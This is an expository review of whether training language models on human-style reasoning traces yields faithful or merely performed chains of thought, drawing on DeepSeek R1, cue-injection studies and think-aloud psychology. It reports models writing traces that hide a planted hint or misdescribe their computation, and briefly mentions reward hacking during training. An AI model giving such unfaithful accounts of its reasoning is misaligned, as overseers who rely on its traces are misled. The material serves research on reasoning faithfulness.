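# Whether rewarding human-style reasoning traces yields faithful or merely performed reasoning

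## What it means for written reasoning to be faithful or performed

Many large language models now write out a series of steps before they answer a question, in ordinary language that reads much like a person working through a problem. The steps improve the answers, especially in mathematics. They also look like an account of how the model reached its answer, and many researchers treat them as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on this technique by what they claimed for it. About 21.7 per cent based a method or a safety argument on the steps being a true account of the model's internal computation, as did 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. Researchers dispute whether the steps are a true account, and the way developers train models to write them may affect whether they are.

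### How a model writes a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next, and a sampling procedure picks one. The program joins that token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write one cycle as

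$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's question, $S_k$ is the sequence after $k$ cycles, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "join to the end". Whatever the model wrote earlier is therefore part of its input later, alongside the question. Nothing else passes from one cycle to the next. (Working systems do store some intermediate values to save time, but only values that the model could recompute from the tokens.)

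Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. They would write down partial results because they have nowhere else to keep them. But much of their thinking would never be written down, and some of the notes might be in a private shorthand.

A reasoning trace, which most of the literature calls a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical trace recalls the Pythagorean theorem, computes 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30 cm. Each cycle can do only limited computation, so once 13 is in the text, later cycles can start from it. A trace can therefore help the model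 even if nobody reads it.

### Three ways to train a trace

A model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows into fine-tuning on examples, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. The link between a reasoning trace and its answer depends most on whether the training signal applies to a finished example, a final answer or a single step.

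The simplest method is imitation. Developers collect questions with worked traces and answers, written by people or by another model, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that each token of an example becomes more probable given the tokens before it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek began training its model R1 on thousands of such examples in a conversational, human-like style. The examples show steps followed by an answer, but not whether the answer depended on the steps.

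Reinforcement learning on an outcome reward needs no example traces. The model attempts each question several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. For R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, DeepSeek drew 16 attempts per question and gave attempt $i$ the score $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and four attempts are right. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. This score applies to the whole attempt, including the trace, so a useless step in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that found the answer. DeepSeek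 also rewarded the model for putting its trace between two tags, but did not score the text between them. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and the responses grew much longer. Many were also hard to read, and some mixed English with Chinese.

Process supervision scores the individual steps of a trace, either alongside the answer or instead of it. The grader may be a person or a process reward model, a second model trained on step labels to predict whether each step is correct. In the triangle problem, a grader would accept a line that gives the hypotenuse as 13 and reject one that gives 16, even if both traces ended at 30 cm. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models on reasoning tasks, for answers or for steps, because in large training runs the model being trained learned to raise its score without reasoning better, a failure known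 as reward hacking. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the decisions behind R1, adds that in general reasoning it is hard to define a step or judge whether an intermediate one is correct.

### Two paths to an answer

By the time the model answers, its input holds both the question and the trace, and the answer can draw on either. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, picture this as two paths:

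question → trace → answer

question → answer

A model can reach an answer through the trace, where the question shapes the written steps and the steps determine the answer. It can also answer directly from the question, by recall or by computation inside the network, without using the steps. This direct path is always available because the question remains in the input. A model can use both paths at once, so dependence on the trace is a matter of degree.

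A reasoning trace drives the answer if changing its content would change the answer. It is faithful if it also does not omit or misstate anything else that decided the answer. It is performed if it reads as working the answer out but the model reached the answer without it, or would have. Calling a trace performed does not imply an intent to deceive. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, use "performative" for a model that is already strongly confident of its final answer but keeps producing what looks like step-by-step reasoning without disclosing that confidence. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes traces that serve as computation from traces that rationalise the answer afterwards.

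Jia and colleagues set three conditions on the prompt $P$, the trace $C$ and the answer $A$. The trace is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so that the entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low. It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known, so that $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. It is necessary if disturbing it changes the answer, which is what it means for the trace to drive the answer.

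The completeness condition is weaker than its name suggests. The quantity $I(P; A \mid C)$ can never exceed $H(A \mid C)$, so any trace that determines the answer passes both tests. Suppose a prompt contains a wrong tip, and the trace presents an argument for the tipped answer without mentioning the tip. A reader can predict the answer from the trace, so $I(P; A \mid C)$ is zero, but the reader does not learn why the argument led to that answer.

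### Driving the answer and describing it

The formula doesn't cover whether the trace is veridical, meaning that it matches the process it describes without leaving out or inventing anything that mattered. A trace can be veridical without driving the answer, and vice versa, though people often treat the two as the same.

The triangle trace can have both. Suppose the model works out the hypotenuse in writing and then adds the three sides as they appear in the text. If an experimenter changes 13 to 14 in the text, the answer becomes 31. The trace is faithful because only the text determined the answer.

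A trace can also help produce an answer while misdescribing how the model reached it. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought a certain option was right. When a cue changed the model's answer, they measured the probability of the new answer after each step of the trace. In two small models trained on R1's outputs, this probability often rose over the course of the trace, though the traces did not acknowledge the cue. A rising probability is weaker evidence of the trace's influence than the effect of editing it, since the extra tokens might help regardless of what they say. Levy and colleagues give a clearer, hypothetical example. A program computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), each from the ones before, but writes every number with ten added: 11,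 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program needs each written number to compute the next, but a reader who takes them at face value is wrong about all of them.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found the reverse. On graduate-level science questions, the model QwQ-32B produced traces that gave the cue as the reason for the answer, while the probability of that answer was high from the start and barely changed. Such a trace is veridical about the cue. But it has little effect on the answer, so it is not faithful reasoning, and if it is not presented as working something out, it is not performed reasoning either.

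Reasoning is most clearly performed in the remaining case, where the trace neither drives the answer nor describes its origin. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended at 4. An analysis of its internal computation indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

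Researchers disagree about how much a veridical trace may leave out. Levy and colleagues point out that a program needs the numbers 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42, but that those numbers don't explain how it did so. They conclude that traces in general are not faithful explanations. Barez and colleagues require only that a trace identify the causes that mattered and relate them correctly, not that it put every internal computation into words. Their standard is more usable, because the stricter one would also rule out every report a person gives of solving a problem.

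### Plausible traces and correct ones

A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a trace is faithful or performed. The reader can judge whether it is plausible, meaning convincing, and, with some checking, whether it is correct, meaning that each step is valid. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes plausibility as the appearance of coherence and logical consistency, whether or not the underlying reasoning is valid. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of themselves are plausible by default because of how developers train the models.

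An explanation can be plausible and correct without being veridical. Lindsey and colleagues, as Barez and colleagues report, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the network, they found features for ordinary addition working alongside something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a valid method but leaves out the lookup table.

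A faithful trace can also contain a mistake. If a model miscalculates the hypotenuse as 14, writes 14 down and answers 31, its trace is still faithful. Barez and colleagues also describe a trace that gives the hypotenuse as 16 and later refers to "the hypotenuse length of 13" without noting a correction. The final answer is right, and the step that gave 16 cannot have led to it.

The literature is inconsistent about whether faithful reasoning must also be correct. Barez and colleagues, in an earlier version of their paper, defined a faithful explanation as one that is procedurally correct and reflects the model's decision process. In the 2026 version, they say that sound reasoning is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but they still list soundness among four criteria they call jointly necessary. Leaving correctness out of the definition is simpler, and it allows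 an honest record of a mistake to count as faithful.

### The question about reward

Developers have good reasons to want traces that people can follow. After R1-Zero mixed languages in its traces, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. This made the traces more readable but slightly worsened the model's performance. Rewards like this favor text that people find well reasoned. Do they also make the model's answer depend more on the trace?

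A reward based only on the written trace and answer cannot distinguish faithful reasoning from performed reasoning. If two models write the same trace and answer, but one derives the answer from the steps and the other derives it directly from the question, they earn the same score. Training might still favour using the trace, if clear and orderly steps make the answer easier to compute. It might equally improve the writing while the model still derives its answer directly from the question.

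An experimenter can compare a model before and after it is rewarded for human-style reasoning traces, measuring how often editing the trace changes the answer and how often the trace mentions a cue planted in the prompt when that cue influenced the answer. If readers come to prefer the traces but neither rate rises, the training has improved the writing without making it measurably more faithful. However, nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

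Psychologists have argued for almost fifty years over what people's verbal reports reveal about their thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, held that people who explain their own behaviour are often guessing at a likely cause. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, answered that words spoken during a task can be sound evidence of what a person is attending to. More recently, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people were often accurate about how they had chosen between homes or films, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) contends that the sceptics mistook the causes of a mental process for the process itself. The dispute bears on language models because both sides had to find ways to check a fluent report against a process they could not see.

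## When thinking aloud is good evidence of thinking

Ericsson and Simon argued that a psychologist who records speech needs a theory of how people come to say what they say, just as a physicist who weighs an object needs at least a rudimentary theory of the pan balance. They treated words as behaviour, like reaction times or eye movements, and did not assume that people describe their own thinking accurately. They asked what a person must have had in memory to say those words.

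On this view, some reports are much better evidence than others, even if they contain the same information. Suppose someone solved a puzzle by first reaching an intermediate goal, X. If an experimenter asks, "Did you use X as a subgoal?", the person can say yes without consulting any memory of the puzzle. Asking whether they used any subgoals, and which, is better, though the question still hints at what the experimenter expects to hear. The evidence is strongest when the person says, unprompted and while working, that they are trying to get X, and then that they have got it. Those remarks are hard to explain unless the person had X in mind.

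### What short-term memory holds

The model is based on a fairly uncontroversial picture of memory. Short-term memory holds only a few familiar items at once, perhaps four, and new items can push out old ones. Long-term memory is very large and lasting, but storing a new item there takes about eight to ten seconds. Ericsson and Simon call information "heeded" when a person is attending to it and so holding it in short-term memory. Thinking aloud turns heeded information into speech. To report anything else, a person must first retrieve it from long-term memory, if it is there.

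Their example is mental arithmetic. To multiply 17 by 45, a person might start with 7 times 45. Seven fives are 35, so they carry the 3 and reach an intermediate product of 315. They then multiply 45 by the 1 in 17, which stands for ten, and add 450 to 315 to get 765. At various moments short-term memory would contain the two original numbers, the 7, the carried 3, the 315 and finally the 765, and the person could report all of these. They also affect the result, since someone who misremembered 315 as 325 would finish at 775.

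By contrast, most adults adding 3 and 4 recall the sum without any intermediate steps they could notice. Their short-term memory might hold "3", "4", "plus" and "7", so if asked how they did it, they can repeat the problem and the answer. They might also describe counting up from 3, but they would be describing a way to add that had no basis in what they had just done.

So a think-aloud report leaves out very fast mental steps. Ericsson and Simon expected it to capture processes that last a second or two. Recognising a familiar face or word may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, and its intermediate stages never enter short-term memory. A person can report that they recognised a friend but not which features of the face they used.

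### What practice removes

Practice can leave people unable to report the steps of a process. Ericsson and Simon compare this to the difference between interpreting and compiling a computer program. An interpreter works through a program's instructions one at a time, whereas a compiler translates the whole program in advance into a form the machine can run directly. Similarly, a highly practised process runs without putting its intermediate results into short-term memory. It typically becomes about ten times as fast and leaves much less to report, so an expert may say less about a problem than a novice would.

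In Rees and Israel's 1935 experiment, people solved a long series of anagrams that all had the same simple rearrangement of letters. When an anagram had several solutions, they picked the one that fitted the pattern, yet they did not report noticing any pattern. With a more complex rearrangement, people did notice. Ericsson and Simon suggest that people solved the simple anagrams too quickly for any intermediate step to reach short-term memory. They infer this from the speed of similar solutions, as nobody observed the steps themselves.

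A think-aloud report can also be incomplete because people attend to something without saying it, especially when the task is demanding. If they report later, they may have forgotten it. An experimenter therefore can't conclude much from an omission alone. The step may never have happened, it may have happened automatically, or the person may have been too busy to mention it.

### Three levels of report

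What people attend to isn't always in words. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization by how much a person has to do between attending to something and saying it.

- At Level 1, the information is already verbal, like a number that someone is repeating silently, and the person only has to say it.
- At Level 2, the information has another form, such as a mental image, and the person has to find words for it. They do not look for any further information.
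- At Level 3, the person has to select or infer something before speaking. A driver who must report every traffic hazard has to keep checking whether what they see counts as one. A person who must give a reason for each move in a puzzle may have to work out what the reason was.

The model predicts that Level 1 speech does not affect the task, even its speed. Level 2 speech may slow the task and leave gaps in the report, but it should leave the course of the thinking largely unchanged. Level 3 speech may change the thinking itself, an effect psychologists call reactivity.

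The intended audience also affects what people say. Ericsson and Simon cite work by Werner and Kaplan on how people put nonverbal material into words. Descriptions people made for their own later use were compact and full of private references. Describing the material to somebody else took more processing, because the speaker had to find references the other person would understand.

The same distinction appears in three arrangements of speech and task. In one, they are separate. A person might count backwards by threes while looking at a picture, and the counting would reveal nothing about the looking, though it could interfere with it. In another, the task produces the information and speech only passes it on:

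task → heeded information → speech

In the remaining arrangement, the experimenter specifies the form or content of the speech, and the person has to attend to information that will meet the specification. That information then affects the task as well:

required form and content → heeded information → speech and task

Thinking aloud is meant to follow the middle arrangement. A request for explanations usually produces the last one.

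### Why asking for reasons changes the thinking

People who are only thinking aloud seldom give reasons for what they do. To give a reason, they have to relate a move to a goal or a rule, and they may not have been attending to that relation. Ericsson and Simon write that explanations require "extending the information and relations heeded". Once people have found the reason, it is in short-term memory and can influence their next move.

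Gagné and Smith tested the effect in 1962 with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. During training on versions with two to five disks, some people had to state a reason for each move. They found shorter solutions than people who did not have to, and did much better on a later version with six disks. Gagné and Smith thought the requirement had forced people to think.

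Speaking aloud does not seem to have caused the improvement. When Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment in 1971, some people gave their reasons aloud and others gave them silently. Both groups needed fewer moves than a control group, and the two did not differ from each other. This result is useful to a teacher, but it is a problem for an experimenter who wants to know how people ordinarily solve the puzzle, because the reasons come from a process that the request helped to create.

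Asking for an explanation does not always have this effect. Brehmer asked people to predict a number from the length of a line and, after each prediction, to state their rule clearly enough for somebody else to use. They predicted no better or worse than people who kept quiet. Ericsson and Simon reply that people probably had the rule in mind anyway, so stating it added nothing. That may be right, but the theory's weakness is that it can explain either result. If a request changes performance, one can say that people had not been attending to the information, and if it does not, that they had. Ericsson and Simon even propose using the size of the change as a clue to how people do the task. The theory makes a testable prediction only when there is some independent reason to believe that people were, or were not, attending to the information.

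Putting something into words can also make performance worse. *Thoughts Beyond Words* recounts an experiment in which Schooler and Engstler-Schooler had people describe a face they had seen earlier. Those people were then much worse at recognising it than people who had not described it. Describing colours also impaired memory for them, but describing a spoken statement slightly improved memory for it. This fits the distinction between verbal and nonverbal information, since words capture a sentence much better than a face. It is also a reason for caution about Level 2 reports, in which finding the words is supposed to be harmless.

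### Comparing speakers with silent controls

The usual test for reactivity is to give the same problems to people who think aloud and people who work silently. If the two groups differ in accuracy, speaking has probably changed the thinking. In Karpf's 1973 experiment, 40 people thought aloud while learning which feature distinguished the correct letter in a pair, and 20 worked silently. The speakers solved about as many problems as the silent group but took about 50 per cent longer. Newell and Simon compared how people searched for proofs in logic. Seven people who thought aloud explored essentially the same correct and mistaken paths as 64 who had worked silently at another university. Similar paths are stronger evidence than equal scores that speaking didn't change the thinking, because people can reach the same score in different ways.

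Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, set up a harder test with four tasks on which the theory made different predictions. Choosing between gambles and solving anagrams both use words or numbers, so the theory predicted that thinking aloud would not affect accuracy. Adding three three-digit numbers puts a heavy load on short-term memory, so speaking might disrupt the addition. In Raven's matrices, people complete a pattern of figures, so thinking aloud requires them to turn pictures into words. Each of the 24 subjects did all four tasks, thinking aloud on one, working silently on another and reporting afterwards on the other two.

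| Task | Predicted effect on accuracy | Effect of thinking aloud on accuracy | Average time, silent and aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | None | +0.20 | 33.8 and 41.2 seconds |
| Anagrams | None | No reliable change | 14.2 and 20.4 seconds |
| Addition | Possible disruption | −0.14 | 14.8 and 15.9 seconds |
| Raven's matrices | Possible change | No reliable change | 35.8 and 38.4 seconds |

The increase for gambles is the most awkward result for the theory. In one problem, people chose between a 32 per cent chance of $6.90 and a 54 per cent chance of $4.30. They were told to pick the higher expected payoff, which meant multiplying: 0.32 × $6.90 is about $2.21 and 0.54 × $4.30 is about $2.32, so the second gamble is better. Multiplying is tedious, and people often take short cuts. Russo and colleagues speculate that people may have put in more effort because they knew an experimenter would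 hear their mistakes. This fits the increases in both accuracy and time. If they are right, people reported only what they were attending to, as they were supposed to, but having a listener changed what they attended to.

The experiment is small for such a broad question. Each accuracy figure comes from 270 trials, but only six people did each task in each condition, so one or two unusually good or careless people could have changed a result. Still, it shows that the theory did not reliably predict which tasks were safe. The longer times for anagrams also count against the claim that Level 1 speech takes no extra time. The usual explanation for such delays is that speaking is slower than thinking (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013). Russo and colleagues recommended adding a silent control group to any think-aloud study instead of trusting the theory. They still wanted to keep the method, and wrote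 that nothing else gave the same insight into how people process a problem.

In 2011, a meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best found that the average effect of plain thinking aloud on performance was indistinguishable from zero (r = −0.03). Asking participants for additional information, such as explanations, improved performance. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, take this as good evidence that thinking aloud is unlikely to be reactive unless it demands something extra. Ericsson was one of the theory's two originators, but the result covers far more people and tasks than any single experiment.

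An average near zero can result from effects in opposite directions. Russo and colleagues found no overall difference in accuracy across their four tasks because the gain on gambles offset the loss on addition. Double and Birney also describe a clear exception to the general finding. Older adults who thought aloud while doing Raven's matrices scored an average of 11 IQ points higher than those who did not, although nobody had asked them to explain anything. Younger adults showed no gain. Thinking aloud also had no effect on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. The researchers tested whether speaking had helped older people ignore irrelevant information and found no evidence that it had, so the cause remains unknown.

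The largest comparison so far found little reactivity. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. A control group of 60 played without being told to speak. The speakers solved 49 per cent of the problems and the controls 53 per cent, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067). Speakers also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds against 117.7. Every trial ended after three minutes, so their slower pace alone might explain part of the difference in problems solved.

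Wurgaft and colleagues then checked whether the same problems were hard for both groups. If speaking pushed people towards a different method, some problems should have become relatively easier and others harder. They found no sign of this. Success rates on individual problems correlated at 0.79 between speakers and controls, about as closely as between two random groups of speakers (0.83). This is reassuring, though the same problems can be hard under different methods. The researchers discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 spoken trials because the transcripts contained nothing relevant, so the remaining transcripts come from people who were able and willing to talk while doing arithmetic.

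### Reports given afterwards

People who report their thinking after a task have more freedom to reconstruct it than people who report while working. Ericsson and Simon thought a retrospective report could still be useful if it came immediately after a short task, while some of the information the person had paid attention to was still in short-term memory. They were much more doubtful about general questions at the end of a long experiment, such as "How did you do these tasks?" People may answer from a few remembered trials, from solving a problem again in their heads, or from what they know about how the tasks should be done, and they may not know which of these they are doing.

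Russo and colleagues tested reporting afterwards under favourable conditions, with people solving a problem silently and starting their report as soon as they pressed the button to finish. The reports still left out a lot. People who could see only their answer made an average of 4.6 statements about a Raven's matrix, compared with 17.7 from people who thought aloud. For addition, the averages were 7.6 and 10.1. Small steps were lost more than conclusions were. On the addition problems, reports given afterwards had 82 per cent fewer early inferences than thinking aloud did, but only 30 per cent fewer final ones.

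When people described their thinking afterward with the original addition problem in view, they made an average of 13.3 statements, more than those who spoke while adding. (The paper's text calls this a decrease, but its own averages show an increase.) Anyone looking at three numbers can describe the usual way to add them, whether or not they remember doing it, and Russo and colleagues concluded that people had probably fabricated some of the steps. The comparison cannot show whether they did, because people who talked while adding may have left out steps they took. Still, we would expect reconstruction to produce a longer and more orderly report, so extra detail is no reason to trust a retrospective report more.

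### What spoken thoughts predict

A report could leave performance unchanged and still contain nothing of value. One check is whether a transcript helps to predict what the speaker does. This used to be impractical at scale because people had to code every transcript by hand. In the Game of 24 study, two human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to turn 50 transcripts into diagrams of the steps people had tried. At that rate, the full set of 4,947 would have taken 816 hours. A language model coded all of them in under two hours for $74, though it agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

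The diagrams helped explain a pattern in the scores. People solved only 20 per cent of the problems that required division, but 59 per cent of the others. According to the transcripts, 47 per cent of the people who failed at a division problem had never tried dividing. Wurgaft and colleagues take this to mean that people often fail because an operation does not occur to them. The scores alone could not have shown whether people never tried division or tried it and did it badly. The explanation assumes that people who considered dividing would have said so.

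Other researchers have used think-aloud transcripts to predict choices directly. In *Evaluating Predictive Performance and Learning Efficiency of Large Language Models*, Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2024) had 72 students think aloud before making each of 19 choices between gambles. GPT-4 predicted 83.0 per cent of the choices correctly with the transcripts and 51.1 per cent, about chance, with only the gambles. The same team's *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* (2025) used 44,038 transcripts, each paired with a choice. Language models given the transcripts predicted people's decisions better than classic psychological models and neural networks did.

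These results show that what people say is closely related to what they then do, but they are weaker evidence about how people decide. A person who says "I'd rather have the certain money" before pressing the button for it has already stated their choice, so a model can predict the choice without learning anything about how they made it.

Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, avoided this problem by testing predictions on choices whose transcripts the language model had not been given. For each of 72 people, the model wrote small programs that might describe how that person chose between gambles. The researchers gave it some of the person's choices, either alone or with transcripts of what the person had said while making them, and then tested the programs on ten further choices. With the transcripts, the programs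 fitted these new choices better for 59.7 per cent of the people, and the average improvement was statistically significant, so what people said about some decisions carried information about others.

With the transcripts, the best program the language model found also belonged to a different family for 69.4 per cent of the people. Often it changed from one that compared the two gambles directly to one that first combined the possible gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble. Different processes can lead to the same choices, so speech ought to help tell them apart. But Xie and colleagues do not report how often two searches that used only a person's choices would have ended in different families, and some of the changes may be due to chance.

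Verbal reports can also improve prediction when researchers do not follow Ericsson and Simon's instructions. TU Dresden (2025) describes a study in which researchers asked people to explain in writing their choices between lotteries, a kind of request that the theory says can alter thinking. Language models identified the reasons people gave in more than 92 per cent of cases, and models based on those reasons predicted choices better than prospect theory, a standard account of decisions under risk. People's stated reasons can therefore predict their choices well even if they came up with the reasons to answer the question.

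## When people's explanations of themselves are guesses

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people usually explain themselves without consulting any memory of how they thought or chose. Suppose someone says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. They may only have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, picked an obvious reason, and checked that none of their enemies had come, even though their answer sounds like a report of what went on in their mind. The explanation may well be right, but a stranger could have guessed it without knowing anything about their thoughts.

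Other psychologists had already suggested that people are aware of the results of their thinking but not of the thinking itself. Their evidence came mostly from perception and memory, where people readily admit that they don't know how they did something. When asked how they recalled their mother's maiden name, most people can only say that it came to them. Yet the same people will explain at once why they took a job or like a friend. If they have no access to the process, a theory has to explain where these answers come from and why they are often right.

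Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain themselves by judging how plausible it is that a certain cause would have had a certain effect, based on beliefs they already held. Some of these beliefs are explicit rules, like stopping because the traffic light is changing. Others are common assumptions about what affects people, or patterns they think they have noticed in themselves. If no such belief applies, they may look for a cause that resembles the effect. Many of these beliefs are true, so many of the explanations are too. Explanations should be accurate when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice and there are few other plausible candidates, as when someone dislikes a stranger who has just hit them.

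### Causes that people overlooked

Nisbett and Wilson tested the theory in a series of small experiments. In each, they changed one feature of a situation, compared groups to measure its effect, and asked people whether it had affected them.

In one experiment, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs. The experimenters had chosen eight of the pairs to bring particular words to mind later. For example, they expected students who had memorised "ocean-moon" to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight pairs worked, and on average they raised the frequency of the target words from 10 to 20 per cent. Immediately afterwards, the students explained each answer. Nearly all could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked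 the box.

Some of the students' explanations were probably right. If 10 per cent of students say "Tide" without the cue and 20 per cent say it with the cue, about half of the cued students who said it would have said it anyway. The experiment shows that the group's explanations left out a cause, but it can't show which students that cause affected.

Nisbett and Wilson then asked directly about the word pairs, and about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. For each target word, the experimenters divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced. This ratio ranged from 0 per cent, where nobody reported an influence, to 244 per cent, where more than twice as many students reported one as the cue had probably affected. The students who said yes seem to have been guessing as well.

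In the best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people with the smell of the garments. They found a similar preference for the right among 378 people who compared four different nightgowns. They did not know the cause, but thought that shoppers might be in the habit of holding off on the first things they see.

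People could also get cause and effect backwards. Students watched an interview in which a teacher with a European accent behaved either warmly or coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the cold version denied that disliking him had affected how they rated these traits, and said the traits had made them like him less.

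### Causes that had no effect

People also reported influences that the experimenters could not detect. In one study, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown while washing her. Some read the full extract. For others, Nisbett and Wilson removed a passage about the baby's messy crib, a physical description of the baby, or both. The cuts made no detectable difference to how strongly the extract affected the students, and the averages differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the passages then looked at them and predicted almost the same effects as the other students had reported.

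Another 90 students watched a short documentary, some while a power saw ran in the hall and some with the projector out of focus. Neither distraction measurably affected their ratings of the film. Of those who heard the saw, 55 per cent said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27 per cent said this about the poor focus. Nisbett and Wilson describe the answers about focus as the one case of reasonably good accuracy they found.

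These results are less convincing than the ones about overlooked causes, because an average can stay the same even when a passage leaves some readers more moved and others less. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that people may have said what they thought the experimenter expected.

They had looked for situations where people would misjudge themselves, so the experiments can't tell us how often this happens in ordinary life. But they were bad at finding such situations. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did influence people. Their predictions were no more accurate than their subjects' reports.

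### What a stranger would have said

People would make mistakes in explaining themselves whether they had no access to their own thinking or only poor access, so mistakes alone do not show where an explanation comes from. But if people are guessing from common beliefs, they should make the same mistakes as someone who was never in the experiment.

Nisbett and Wilson described several experiments to outside observers. In the word-pair study, the observers' judgements about which cues would work correlated with the students' reports about which cues had worked. Both the judgements and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the cues' real effects. Earlier, Latané and Darley had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present, though they insist that the others made no difference. Observers who heard about these experiments also predicted that the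 presence of others would make no difference.

Nisbett and Bellows made the fullest comparison. They had women read a long application from a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. Five details varied: whether the applicant was physically attractive, had an outstanding academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how each detail had influenced each judgement. The observers, who never saw the application, answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for that person.

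| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

For three of the judgements, the readers had almost no idea what had influenced them, and the observers did about equally badly. For intelligence, the readers were almost perfectly accurate, but this doesn't show that they knew how they had reached their judgement. The observers had not judged this applicant at all, yet their predictions correlated .98 with the actual effects. Both groups could have relied on the common knowledge that a good academic record is supposed to count as a sign of intelligence.

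Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. They would hold experts to the same standard. Stockbrokers' accounts of how they weigh growth and earnings correspond at least partly to the judgements they make, but the brokers may only be repeating what they learned in training. A researcher should check whether a broker's account of their own judgements predicts those judgements any better than their account of a colleague's does.

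### Objections to the argument

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that their cues may often have been necessary for a response without being sufficient for it. If a student said "Tide" both because the word pair had brought the sea to mind and because his mother used Tide, his mother's detergent is a real cause and might be the more important one. They also conceded that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look foolish. In every case the question came seconds or minutes after the event, and people might do better if an experimenter told them to watch their thinking carefully and then interrupted them in the middle of it. Nisbett and Wilson claimed only that whatever access people have is not enough to make their later reports accurate.

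Smith and Miller's 1978 reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, argued that Nisbett and Wilson's theory was unfalsifiable and that it defined causes in a way that ruled out people knowing them. The criticism has some merit. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people can sometimes explain their own behavior better than an observer can, for instance because they know they hate being slapped on the back by strangers, or know they weren't looking at something. But they count this as access to the contents of the mind, not to its processes. Because they do not define a process, it is hard to say what accurate report would count against the theory.

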